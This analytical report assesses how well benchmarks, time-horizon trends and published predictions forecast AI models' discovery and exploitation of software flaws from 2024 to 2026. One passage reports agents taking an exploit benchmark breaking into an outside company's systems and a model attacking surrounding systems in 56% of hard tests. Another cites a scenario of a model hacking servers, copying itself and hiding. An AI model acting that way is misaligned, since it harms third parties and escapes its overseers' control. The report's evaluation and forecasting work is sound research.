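Later results from curl were worse. According to VulnCheck, Anthropic's new free scanning service had sent the project 34 reports that were public by November. The maintainers had decided that 19 were not vulnerabilities, accepted six as low severity and not yet assessed the other nine. The success rate among the 25 assessed reports was therefore 24%, far below the 94% on Anthropic's dashboard. Garrity sees this as a reason to doubt the higher figure. It may be one, but outside firms had not filtered these reports first, and maintainers apply a stricter test than whether a bug is real. Success rates also fall when few flaws remain.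 For example, a tool that finds every flaw but also raises 20 false alarms in each large program would have a success rate of about 91% in a program with 200 flaws and 20% in one with five.

Other maintainers had changed their minds by the summer. Filippo Valsorda, who used to lead the security team for the Go programming language, wrote in *Vulnerability Reports Are Not Special Anymore* (Valsorda, 2026) that language models were as good as almost any security researcher. He thought the hard part was now working out which potential issues were real. This was good confirmation that the change had happened, but it came about half a year after AISLE's results in OpenSSL, so it could only help predict further growth.

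### New techniques and old classes

Almost all of these finds were at levels 3 and 4. Mozilla's engineers saw no new kind of flaw among the 271 that Mythos Preview found in Firefox. The CVEs on Anthropic's dashboard also belong to familiar classes, such as writing outside reserved memory, using memory after freeing it, and letting a visitor's input alter a database query.

Copy Fail, a Linux flaw that became public in April, was less novel than it seemed. Researchers found it with an AI tool in about an hour, and Techzine describes it as a conceptual flaw in how part of the kernel works. But daily.dev (2026) places it in the same class as Dirty Pipe, a flaw from 2022, so it was probably a level 4 find. About a week later, searchers used Copy Fail as a lead to find a related flaw, Dirty Frag, which was therefore a level 3 find.

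The best candidate for level 5 is OpenAI's Linux run, in which the system used at least ten previously unknown exploitation techniques, according to Slashdot. New techniques can count as level 5, but these were new ways to exploit flaws that the system had already found, and the flaws themselves were of a familiar kind. Stone saw the same pattern in the zero-days that human attackers used in 2021.

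"Previously unknown" is also difficult to check. Attackers and the companies that sell exploits keep their best methods secret, so OpenAI can show at most that nobody had published these ten. Independent exploit developers would be better judges than the company. If they agree, the run would settle a forecast that AI would invent a new exploitation technique by the end of 2026, but not a forecast that AI would discover a new class of flaw.

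## Tests built on known flaws lose their value, 2024–2026

Between 2024 and 2026, AI models went from failing most tests built on known software flaws to solving nearly all the tasks in some of them, but their scores were a poor guide to when they would find new flaws. Many of these benchmarks use flaws that people have already found and fixed, so that the right answers are known. Researchers can give many models the same tasks, which gives benchmark scores an advantage for forecasting over counts of new flaws, because those counts depend on how much people spend on searching and what they choose to publish.

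### How CyberGym works

*CyberGym* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) collects 1,507 flaws that OSS-Fuzz had found in 188 open-source projects. For each flaw, an agent receives the source code from just before the fix and a description of the flaw, typically about 24 words long. The agent must write an input that triggers the flaw.

A sanitizer automatically checks each of the agent's inputs on the versions of the program from before and after the fix. To earn credit, an input must cause an error only in the earlier version. If it causes an error in both, it has triggered some other flaw.

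The descriptions reveal a lot about each flaw. Wang and colleagues had a language model reword the developers' own notes about each fix, and they excluded flaws whose notes did not give an approximate location and cause. In one example, the description names the faulty function and the condition that triggers the flaw. The agent still has to build an input that reaches the faulty code, which can be difficult, but it barely has to search for the flaw, so this is level 1 on the scale of novelty.

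The success rate of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 fell from about 9% to 3.5% at level 2, where the agent gets no description of the flaw. The 3.5% is hard to interpret because an agent without a description cannot know which flaw counts, so it may find a different one and get no credit for it.

The public leaderboard uses the version with descriptions. Wang and colleagues count a task as solved if any attempt succeeds, and the number of attempts can differ between entries. A model that solves each task 30% of the time would score 30% with one attempt and, if the attempts were independent, about 66% with three. The real gain is probably smaller, because Shi, Rheem and colleagues (2026) found in *CyberGym-E2E*, a follow-up to the benchmark, that an agent that fails a task once usually fails it again unless someone explains what went wrong.

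### Wrong answers that were new flaws

Claude Sonnet 4 had the best score, 17.9%, when CyberGym came out in June 2025. On a sample of 300 tasks, GPT-5 later scored 22.0% with long reasoning and 7.7% with brief reasoning.

Some answers scored as failures were more valuable than the correct ones because they revealed new flaws, for which the scoring rule gave no credit. Wang and colleagues found 759 inputs that caused errors even in the repaired programs, and 35 of these still caused errors in the newest versions. They traced the 35 to nine or ten previously unknown flaws (the paper gives both numbers), which had been in the code for at least 969 days on average.

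Wang and colleagues then had GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 search the latest versions of 431 projects for any flaw. GPT-4.1 found 7 new flaws and GPT-5 found 22, including 4 that both models found. These 25 different flaws brought the total to 34, up from the 15 in early reports.

Because GPT-5 did better at both tasks, Wang and colleagues concluded that CyberGym is a reliable proxy for real-world ability. This is weak evidence, since with only two models, a score unrelated to discovery would still have ranked them correctly half the time. The search is better evidence that a model can find new flaws while failing nearly four-fifths of a test on known ones.

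### From 18% to above 90%

Scores rose quickly after the first year's results. *Agent Capability Is a System Design Problem*, by the security company depthfirst, says that Anthropic reported about 28% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and credited the increase to better software around the model. A forum post, *Claude Mythos Preview*, lists 66.6% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 83.1% for Mythos Preview. By the time depthfirst published *Graduating from CyberGym Level 1*, several companies claimed more than 90%.

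Epoch AI uses a later figure of 74% for Opus 4.6, from a note Anthropic published with its next model. If the model was the same, the difference of about seven points came from how Anthropic ran or scored the test. That difference is almost half of the original gap between Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview.

Epoch AI treats 95% as the maximum score because it estimates that about 5% of the descriptions are too vague to identify the flaw. It suspects that the real maximum is lower, because the instructions don't say clearly that only the described flaw counts. When any crash counted, the best models succeeded on more than 95% of the tasks. depthfirst found other faults, such as descriptions that did not match the fix, and argues that the difference between 90% and 95% may come from tuning a system to the benchmark. depthfirst competes in this market and has its own internal tests, but its criticism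 is consistent with Epoch AI's.

Near such a ceiling, two models can score 92% and 94% even if one is far better at finding new flaws. Faulty grading can create the same problem. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes SEC-bench Pro, a test with 183 flaws in browser engines. Its public grading program could not reliably identify which flaw an input had triggered, which limited the scores models could reach. OpenAI added another AI agent to check the answers.

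Constantin (2026), in *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing the tests*, quotes a security company's co-founder, who said that its agents had beaten every public cyber benchmark within four weeks and that by late 2025 the team considered these tests useless. This is hard to reconcile with the published CyberGym scores from that autumn, which were still below 30%. The company may have had a much better system than anyone else, or it may have used a looser standard for beating a test.

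### Scores beside new finds

The table lists CyberGym scores beside new flaws that people reported at around the same time. The flaws were not always found by the model in the same row.

| Model and release | CyberGym score | New flaws reported around then |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4, May 2025 | 17.9% | Single finds, such as Heelan's with o3 |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | 22.0% (sample) | 22 in the CyberGym search, 20 from Big Sleep |
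| Claude Sonnet 4.5, September 2025 | About 28% | 12 in OpenSSL, fixed in January 2026 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | 66.6%, later 74% | More than 500 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | 83.1% | Thousands of candidates |

Language models had found new flaws in 2024, before CyberGym existed, so no CyberGym score marked the first find. Models began steadily finding dozens of confirmed new flaws a month when scores were somewhere between 28% and 67%. That range covers more than a third of the scale, and nobody could have known beforehand where in it the change would come. depthfirst reasonably took 28% as a sign that even reproducing known flaws was far from solved, but about four months after Sonnet 4.5's release, Opus 4.6 had found hundreds of new ones.

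The later scores also gave outsiders no advance warning of the finds. Anthropic reported Mythos Preview's thousands of finds on the day it announced the model, which scored 83.1%. It had done the same with Opus 4.6 on 5 February, reporting more than 500 finds when it released the model.

A test without descriptions of the flaws might have been a better guide. CyberGym-E2E uses 920 flaws from 139 projects. An agent gets only the code and has to find a flaw, trigger it and repair it. The standard limit is $10 and 90 minutes per task.

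| Model | Triggered any flaw | Found and repaired the intended flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39.7% | 15.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 47.4% | 20.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 67.9% | 22.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, no spending limit | 66.3% | 26.2% |

GPT-5.4 repaired a flaw in 65.9% of the tasks, but in about two-thirds of those tasks the flaw was not the intended one. Shi and colleagues count these repairs as successes, which is sensible for a test of searching for flaws. The flaws are not necessarily new discoveries, though, because the tasks use old versions of the programs and other people may have reported many of the same flaws since.

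The spending limit affected scores as much as the choice of model did. Removing the $10 limit raised Opus 4.6's score from 39.7% to 66.3%, almost level with GPT-5.4.

### Remembering an answer

A model can also do well on known flaws because it learned the answers in training. CyberGym's flaws and their fixes became public between 2017 and April 2025, so a model's training data may include reports of the flaws. The data may instead include only the repaired code, but that could be enough to help the model spot the faulty version.

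The usual check is to compare a model's performance on flaws from before and after the end of its training data. A model that relies on memory should do worse on the later flaws. The first three rows below are from CyberGym and the other two are from CyberGym-E2E.

| Model | Earlier flaws solved | Later flaws solved |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 11.9% | 12.5% |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 7.7% | 8.0% |
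| GPT-4.1 | 9.7% | 5.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, no spending limit | 34.2% | 34.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 21.7% | 13.0% |

None of the differences is statistically significant, and both teams concluded that memory had little effect. That seems right for the Claude models, but GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.2 each did about 40% worse on the later flaws, and the samples are too small to rule out an effect of memory. GPT-4.1 solved 8 of 142 later flaws, so its true success rate could be from about 3% to 11%.

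Researchers have also seen models recall information about known flaws. When Carlini and colleagues asked Mythos Preview to exploit a set of known Linux flaws, it referred in a few cases to other people's published guides. OpenAI gave its model GPT-6 Astra the description and fix for one flaw in V8, the engine that runs web page code in Chrome. Astra failed to exploit that flaw, then recalled another one from 2024 and used it to take control of the program.

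By April 2026 Anthropic had turned to searching for new flaws as its main test, partly because a flaw that nobody has reported can't be in the training data. Finding one is therefore evidence that the model searched for it rather than remembered it.

### The break between Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview

Models released about two months apart scored very differently on two of Anthropic's internal tests. One was the crash test from the previous section, which uses OSS-Fuzz projects. Anthropic graded the worst crash from each run on a scale from 1 (a basic crash) to 5 (complete control over what the program does next). Opus 4.6 reached level 3 once and never went higher. Mythos Preview had a handful of crashes at levels 3 and 4, and ten at level 5, all in programs with the latest fixes.

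The number of mild crashes only about doubled, so the break was mostly in severity, which depends on what a model can do with a flaw after finding it. Epoch AI cites later results from an OSS-Fuzz test in which Opus 4.8 caused a crash 61.5% of the time, Mythos Preview 76.7% and its successor, Mythos 5, 80%. Mythos Preview therefore caused crashes about a quarter more often than Opus 4.8. Anthropic must have changed the test or how it counted, since the earlier 595 mild crashes in 7,000 runs come to only about 8.5%.

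The other test, which used Firefox, had a far more dramatic result. Opus 4.6 produced a working exploit twice in several hundred attempts, and Mythos Preview did so 181 times. Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked* explains that the test included five attempts at each of 50 known flaws, so Mythos Preview succeeded in 72.4% of 250 attempts.

Each attempt in this test began with a flaw that the older model, Opus 4.6, had already found, so the roughly 90-fold improvement was in exploiting flaws rather than finding them. Anthropic had also removed some of Firefox's defences, including the sandbox that confines web page code, and nobody outside the company has repeated the test. Someone who used the Firefox numbers to forecast new finds would have expected a far larger jump than the doubling in mild crashes.

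### Harder tests of exploitation

Two public benchmarks released in the spring of 2026 left room for models to improve. ExploitBench, co-created by David Brumley, whose team built Mayhem, gives a model 41 known flaws in V8, with a description and the fix for each. A program checks which of 16 steps towards full control the model can demonstrate, so a model gets credit for partial progress.

ExploitGym uses 898 known flaws in V8, Linux and other programs. Its scoring is stricter because a model has to run its own code on the target and use the intended flaw. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) gives early results for both.

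| Test | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench, full control | 0 of 41 | 21 of 41 |
| ExploitGym, through the intended flaw | 15 of 898 | 157 of 898 |
| ExploitGym, through any flaw | 36 of 898 | 226 of 898 |

Mythos Preview solved 69 ExploitGym tasks through a flaw other than the intended one. Such cases earn no credit, although some could involve discoveries.

Models had room to improve on ExploitBench for about four months. Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol scored 78.5% and Astra, which OpenAI released in September, scored 100%. On ExploitGym, Sol scored 30.3% and Astra 42.4%. ExploitGym's creators told Epoch AI that only 60% to 70% of the flaws can be exploited in the way the test requires, so Astra may be closer to the highest achievable score than it appears.

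Models can also cheat on these tests. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that agents taking ExploitGym broke into the systems of an outside company, Hugging Face. OpenAI later used the hardest tasks to test whether models would attack surrounding systems when they could not solve the problem. Sol tried to attack them in 56% of these tests and Astra in none. OpenAI's reported scores come from a version of ExploitGym that keeps the agent offline.

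### Flaws from after the training cutoff

OpenAI suspected that memorization had inflated Astra's perfect score on ExploitBench. It therefore built a new test from 20 severe V8 flaws that became public between June and August 2026, after Astra's training data ended. Astra scored 39.0% on this test, according to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*.

The drop from 100% to 39.0% probably exaggerates how much Astra had remembered. The 100% is based on the best of five attempts at each flaw, while the 39.0% must be an average over several attempts or include partial credit, because a simple count of solved flaws out of 20 would give a multiple of 5%. The original benchmark also consists of flaws that experts know or strongly suspect to be exploitable, and some of the new ones may not be. OpenAI's comparison of Astra with Sol avoids most of these problems because both models faced the same recent flaws. Astra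 took full control much more often and used far less text to do so.

This was still a test of exploiting known flaws, but during it Astra found two unreported flaws and used them in its attacks. OpenAI began reporting both to the maintainers. These two finds are more informative than the 39.0% for forecasting the discovery of new flaws.

### Tests without a planted answer

FrontierCyber, from the security company Irregular, tests models on current software and devices. A model gets a goal, such as changing data it should not be able to change, and nobody has planted a flaw or prepared a route to the goal. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that Sol solved 34 of 226 challenges and Astra solved 86.

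| Predicted difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite (7 challenges) | 0% | 0% |

The difficulty labels are not very reliable. Sol did slightly better on the hard challenges than on the easy ones, and Astra did better on the hard ones than on the medium ones. The zeros in the last row are also weaker evidence of a limit on the models' ability than they seem, because a model with a one-in-three chance of solving each of the seven Elite challenges would fail all of them about 6% of the time.

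Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, but OpenAI's experts watched Astra find unreported flaws in a hardened browser and build a working attack on the official release. The work took 41 hours in total and used up to 64 cooperating agents, with no technical hints from the experts. The two teams may define "hardened" differently, or Irregular may have allowed less time. Either way, a failure within one test's limits is not good evidence that the model would fail with more time or computing power.

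A model can solve some FrontierCyber challenges by exploiting a known flaw in a realistic set-up, so Astra's 86 successes are not 86 new flaws. Irregular says Astra did find several previously unreported flaws that Sol missed, including one in a widely used database and one that let a phone app alter text messages it was only allowed to read.

In December the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) published results from Zero Energy, a simulated company network. The network's design had passed a security review and nobody had planted a way in, according to AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026). GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on all 12 attempts, while Sol failed every time. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 of its completed runs, and a technical fault stopped the twelfth, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026).

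The test conditions favoured the models. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) notes that AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, no security team was defending the network, and a set-up error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start. A model can also break into a network using only weak settings and known flaws, so a successful attack does not by itself prove that the model discovered a new software flaw.

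Forecasters also had very little warning before models solved Zero Energy. Shanklin (2026), in *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*, reports that AISI had expected its test to hold "for a lot longer". The success rate went from zero to 100% between one generation of models and the next, with no intermediate scores to project from. Scores on CyberGym rose more slowly, so forecasters could at least see that models were improving.

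### Tests that wear out

Tests on unreported flaws are hard to repeat. OpenAI's internal Sandbox Bench has 22 challenges, and all but one of the flaws were unreported when OpenAI tested its models. Astra solved 10 and Sol solved one. Neither model could have been trained on descriptions of the unreported flaws, so this is strong evidence of improvement. But OpenAI is reporting the flaws so that developers can fix them. Once the details are public, Sandbox Bench will become another test on known flaws, and later models may learn the answers in training.

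The set of 20 recent V8 flaws has the same problem, since the training data for a 2027 model may describe all of them. OpenAI can collect newer flaws, but the new set may be easier or harder. FrontierCyber changes too, because software makers repair the flaws that models find. If a model solves 100 challenges next year, the increase from 86 could come from a better model or from weaker software.

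Testing an old model alongside each new one solves part of this problem. Irregular ran Sol and Astra on the same version of FrontierCyber, so its finding that Astra solved about 2.5 times as many challenges does not depend on how difficult that version was. A forecaster could track such ratios across model generations if companies keep old models available and pay to run them again.

Outsiders also have to trust the companies' accounts of these tests. OpenAI and Irregular have good reason to withhold details of flaws that attackers could still use, but they could publish the number of flaws. Irregular says only that Astra found "multiple" unreported flaws, which is too vague to settle a forecast of at least ten.

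## Trend lines and predictions, 2023–2026

Once models pass nearly every task in a test, their scores no longer show whether progress is speeding up. To track a trend over several years, researchers therefore use tasks that take human experts anywhere from a few seconds to more than a day. They measure each model's time horizon, which is the length of task, in human expert time, that the model completes at a stated success rate.

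### How researchers fit a time horizon

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, uses the method for software engineering. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) describes a set of about 230 tasks. METR times skilled people on them, or estimates the time if nobody has finished the task. Each model typically attempts each task eight times, and METR fits a curve to the results:

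chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)

Here t is the time the task takes a person, h is the model's 50% horizon, and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. If h is 60 minutes and β is 1, the model succeeds on 80% of 15-minute tasks, half of one-hour tasks and 20% of four-hour tasks, so its 80% horizon is 15 minutes. Both horizons measure how long tasks take a person, not how long the model works on them.

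These estimates are imprecise, and the choice of tasks alone often leaves an uncertainty of a factor of two in each direction. METR put the 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours. When its analyst changed the data so that the model passed every task shorter than 15 minutes, the estimate fell to 9 hours, even though the model's results had only improved. The model's occasional failures on very easy tasks had flattened the fitted curve of success rate against task length, and a flatter curve falls to 50% at a longer task length. Leaving out METR's public tasks cut the estimate to about 7 hours.

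### From a doubling time to a date

The horizons of the best models have grown roughly exponentially, so researchers summarise the trend as a doubling time. A forecaster can turn that into a date with one line of arithmetic:

months to wait = doubling time × log₂(target horizon / current horizon)

Lyptus Research, an Australian non-profit, fitted such a trend to 291 tasks in offensive cybersecurity. Ten professionals helped establish how long the tasks take humans. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 452*, quotes a doubling time of 9.8 months for leading models since 2019 and 5.7 months for those since 2024. OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, released in February 2026, had a 50% horizon of 3.1 hours.

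A horizon of 40 hours, a working week, is 12.9 times the current horizon of 3.1 hours, or about 3.7 doublings away. Models would reach it in 21 months (November 2027) if the horizon doubles every 5.7 months, or in 36 months (February 2029) if it doubles every 9.8 months. Both dates come from the same study, and they differ by 15 months only because the trend lines start at different points. If the estimate of the current horizon is off by a factor of two, either date would move by one doubling time.

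Several groups have published doubling times. The METR figures come from *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), which gives them in days.

| Who measured | Kind of task | Models covered | Doubling time | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR | Software | 2019–2025 | 6.4 months | 3.6-fold |
| METR | Software | Since 2023 | 4.3 months | 6.9-fold |
| Lyptus | Cybersecurity | Since 2019 | 9.8 months | 2.3-fold |
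| Lyptus | Cybersecurity | Since 2024 | 5.7 months | 4.3-fold |
| AISI, November 2025 | Cybersecurity | Up to that date | 8 months | 2.8-fold |
| AISI, February 2026 | Cybersecurity | Since late 2024 | 4.7 months | 5.9-fold |

METR and Lyptus both found faster growth when they looked only at recent models, and AISI's estimate also shortened within three months. Reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before they answer, arrived in late 2024 and are a likely cause. A short window contains few models, so one unusual release can distort the trend. However, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that leaving out any single model changed the 4.7-month estimate to between 4.1 and 5.0 months, so the acceleration did not depend on one release.

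AISI used an 80% success rate, a stricter standard than Lyptus's, which lowers the horizon. The two groups' doubling times are still roughly comparable, because AISI's November estimate was the same at 50% and 80% success rates.

### When the models left the trend line

In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 far exceeded both of AISI's trends. AISI had warned that its curve was "not a future prediction", and anyone who used it as one would have underestimated the pace of progress, even with the faster estimate.

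AISI has too few long tasks to measure precisely how far the two models exceeded the trend. Its longest task takes an expert 12 hours, and only six take eight hours or more. Mythos Preview solved all six every time, so its horizon is somewhere beyond them.

Some forecasters drop such models from the fit. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026), a study of coding agents, projects METR's trend to tasks that take a working week, month and year, but omits models whose 50% horizon is longer than 16 hours. This keeps unreliable estimates out of the trend line but removes the models most likely to show a change of pace. The study also resamples its models 10,000 times to produce a range of dates. That range reflects uncertainty about which models to include, but not uncertainty about the tasks, which METR considers the larger problem.

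An earlier forecast shows how much the choice of tasks can matter. In a self-funded study in mid-2025, software engineer Sean Peters measured a doubling time of about five months in cybersecurity and a best 50% horizon of six minutes. Extending his line by eight months gives about 18 minutes for February 2026. Lyptus measured more than three hours, about ten times as long. Peters says in *3 months career transition into AI safety research software engineering* that Lyptus grew out of his work.

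Most of that gap probably came from measurement. Extending Lyptus's 5.7-month doubling trend back from February 2026 gives a horizon of roughly an hour for mid-2025, not six minutes. Peters estimated most human times with help from AI, and for the hardest tasks he used the time of the first team to solve them in a competition. Elite teams work fast, so using their times makes tasks look shorter and lowers the model's measured horizon. His doubling time held up well, but a tenfold error in the starting point would shift the forecast date for any given horizon by about a year and a half.

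### Seven months ahead of what?

Epoch AI's Cyber-ECI, an index built from about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks, doesn't require data on how long tasks take humans. It estimates model ability and benchmark difficulty together, so a score of 60% on a hard benchmark counts for more than 60% on an easy one. This also allows a new model to be placed on the scale even if it has been tested on only some of the benchmarks.

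Epoch AI fits a straight line to the scores of leading models since early 2025 and converts a model's lead over that line into time. In a hypothetical case where the line rises two points a month, a new model scoring 14 points above it is seven months ahead. Epoch AI estimated that Mythos Preview was seven months ahead, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months, and that GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead, with an interval of 1 to 5 months.

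The two intervals overlap, but Epoch AI is confident that Mythos Preview was better at building exploits. Much of its lead came from a few tests, including the two exploitation benchmarks that still had room for improvement. Early comparisons made the two models look almost equal, partly because they used an older version of Mythos Preview and partly because both models scored near the maximum on many tests.

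The important uncertainty for a forecaster is whether Mythos Preview was a one-off gain or a change in the rate of progress, since a single point above the trend line fits both. If progress returned to its old rate after the jump, every later date in the forecast moves about seven months earlier. If the rate has changed, the forecast's error grows each month.

### Results rise with the budget

A model's horizon also depends on how much work the testers let it do. They usually set the limit in tokens, the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes. According to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*, GPT-5.3-Codex's horizon rose from 3.1 hours with a limit of two million tokens to 10.5 hours with ten million.

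Giving the same model a budget five times as large lengthens its horizon by almost 1.8 doublings, or about ten months of progress at Lyptus's recent pace. In the earlier example, starting from 10.5 hours brings the forecast date for a 40-hour horizon forward from November 2027 to January 2027.

AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* found that the success rate rises roughly with the logarithm of the token budget, so each doubling adds about the same number of percentage points. AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with two million tokens and 30% with 50 million. That increase is about 4.6 doublings, so each adds a little over five points, and doubling again to 100 million should bring the rate to about 35%. The cost grows much faster than the success rate, but a run with 50 million tokens cost AISI only about $10 on average. About 8% of the tasks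 were solved only after AISI raised the limit from 10 million tokens to 50 million.

Longer simulated attacks follow the same pattern. *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, from AISI, reports gains of up to 59% from raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens, with no sign of a plateau. Newer models also did better with the same budget. On a 32-step attack, the average number of steps completed with 10 million tokens rose from 1.7 for GPT-4o to 9.8 for Opus 4.6, released 18 months later.

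AISI capped its trend-line tests at 2.5 million tokens so that it could compare old and new models. The cap is sensible for measuring a trend, but it makes the trend a poor guide to what a well-funded group can already do. Forecasters could use expensive runs of today's models to preview what later models may do at lower cost.

### Forecasting rare successes

A search for new flaws also involves many separate attempts, and one success may be enough. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic published a method for this kind of problem in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*. It was designed to predict whether a model that behaved safely in a small test would do something dangerous after far more requests.

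The method estimates, for each request in a small sample, the probability that the model will produce the unwanted behaviour. The researchers found that the highest of these probabilities grows predictably as the sample gets larger. In an invented example, the riskiest of 100 requests has a one in 100 million chance of producing the behaviour, and the riskiest of 10,000 has a one in 10,000 chance. If the number of zeros halves again with the next hundredfold increase in the sample, the riskiest of a million requests will have a one in 100 chance. The researchers' forecasts worked for up to about a thousand times as many requests as they had tested.

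Researchers could treat pieces of software as the requests and a confirmed new flaw as the behaviour. A test on 1,000 programs might then help predict the result of searching a million. However, the tiny probabilities are hard to measure. For a short, fixed answer, researchers can calculate them from the probabilities the model gives each word. But a search for a flaw involves many steps and many possible routes to success, so they would have to estimate most of the probabilities by running the search repeatedly. The method also needs the larger collection to resemble the sample, and heavily audited programs such as OpenSSH may not resemble 1,000 programs chosen at random.

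### Whether task length can date a first find

Language models found their first new flaws when their time horizons were short. Peters's trend implies a 50% horizon of about two minutes for October 2024, when Big Sleep found its flaw in SQLite. Lyptus's recent trend, extended back from February 2026, implies a little under half an hour. A forecaster who expected the first find when horizons reached a day or a week, a reasonable guess for expert work, would have been more than a year late.

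The fitted curve helps explain why. A model with a six-minute horizon and β equal to 1 has a 1 / (1 + 100), or about 1%, chance of completing a task that takes an expert ten hours. By the formula for repeated runs, 100 independent attempts have about a 63% chance of producing at least one success. The horizon is the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, but a first find needs only one success in as many attempts as someone is willing to pay for.

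The 63% is probably too high, because an agent that has failed a task once is likely to fail it again. The curve is also least reliable for tasks a hundred times longer than the horizon. Correcting for both problems would change the number of attempts needed, but nobody could have predicted that number in advance anyway.

A deeper problem with using task length is that no one knows how long an expert would need to find a flaw that nobody has found, or whether a given program contains one. Researchers can time a person on the tasks in these tests because every task has a solution.

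Horizons are more promising for forecasting how many flaws a sustained search will find. In the same example, doubling the horizon to 12 minutes raises the chance of success on the ten-hour task from 1 in 101 to 1 in 51. If each attempt costs the same, the cost per success falls by almost half. If the horizon doubles every five or six months, the same budget would then find roughly twice as many flaws with each doubling, at least until the easier ones run out. This forecast assumes that β is close to 1 and that real searches behave like test tasks, but researchers could check it by repeating a search with successive models and a fixed budget.

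### Scoring the predictions

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) also published two written predictions, *The near-term impact of AI on the cyber threat* in January 2024 and *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027* in May 2025. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues, 2025), published between the two, is a detailed story about how a fictional leading company develops superhuman AI. AI Digest, which explains AI progress to the public, asked 421 people to forecast the results of 2025, and Epoch AI analysed their answers.

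| Date | Forecaster | Prediction | Outcome by December 2026 | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2024 | NCSC | More advanced uses of AI in attacks "unlikely to be realised before 2025" | First documented attack run largely by AI disclosed in late 2025 | None on the public record |
| January 2024 | NCSC | Vulnerability research will still "rely on human expertise" in the near term | Models found flaws alone from 2024, with people choosing targets | Too vague to score |
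| About January 2025 | AI Digest survey | Best Cybench score of 62% by the end of 2025 | 82% | 20 points too low |
| About January 2025 | AI Digest survey | 60% chance that OpenAI's cyber risk rating rises from low to medium in 2025 | It rose | Brier score 0.16 |
| April 2025 | *AI 2027* | Leading model is "a good hacker" by late 2025 | Models were finding new flaws | Too vague to score |
| April 2025 | *AI 2027* | By January 2027, leading model could hack into AI servers, copy itself and stay hidden | Agents broke into an outside AI company in 2026 | Hacking came early; the rest is open |
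| May 2025 | NCSC | AI "highly likely" to enhance zero-day discovery for skilled attackers to 2027 | Discovery improved greatly, mostly in public work by defenders | Right direction; too vague for a number |
| May 2025 | NCSC | Fully automated advanced attacks "unlikely to 2027" | Models completed such attacks on simulated networks | Too cautious if simulations count |
| December 2025 | OpenAI | Coming models may reach its "High" cyber rating | GPT-5.3-Codex got it in February 2026 | Right; no date or probability |
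| March 2026 | Anthropic, in a leaked draft | A wave of models will "far outpace the efforts of defenders" | Stronger models followed | Too vague to score |
| April 2026 | Anthropic | A rival matches Mythos Preview in 6 to 18 months | By September at the latest | Too slow, even at the short end |

The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A 60% forecast of something that happens scores (1 − 0.6)² = 0.16. A perfect forecast scores 0, and always guessing 50% scores 0.25.

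The NCSC's wording can be scored because UK intelligence analysts use a published scale on which "unlikely" means about 25–35% and "highly likely" about 80–90%. Its forecast that automated attacks were unlikely would therefore score roughly 0.49 if they happen and 0.09 if they don't. The result depends on what counts as an automated attack. According to Epoch AI's *OpenAI accidentally hacked Hugging Face*, AISI found that GPT-5.6 Sol and Mythos 5 could both consistently take over a realistic simulation of a company network, in attacks that would take experts several working days. But simulations usually lack active defenders, and the NCSC probably had real attacks in mind. The NCSC also left unclear whether "to 2027" includes that year.

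In its May 2025 assessment, the NCSC made a better prediction, that the most important AI development in cyber security would "highly likely" come from finding and exploiting flaws. This looks right after the events of 2026. In its 2024 assessment, the NCSC had expected AI to help attackers mainly with deception, such as phishing, and had expected any gains in finding flaws to go only to people who were already capable. That held for most of the two years the assessment covered. By 2026, though, a reporter with no coding experience had found a critical flaw in six hours, and Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) concluded in the title of their paper that *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*.

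### Precise wording that nobody can check

Some predictions in *AI 2027* are precisely defined, but few people could ever check them. In *Security Forecast*, Dean (2025) defines the scenario's Cybench forecast as the score of the best internal model, with up to ten submissions per task, at no more than the cost of a human. Dean also defines a "hacking horizon" by the time that a top five-person team would need. Outsiders can't test an internal model, and the human times in the main studies come mostly from individuals.

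AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), an assessment of its own scenario, put progress across all quantitative measures at about 65% of the predicted pace. If the pace was even, ten months of real time produced roughly six and a half months of the predicted progress.

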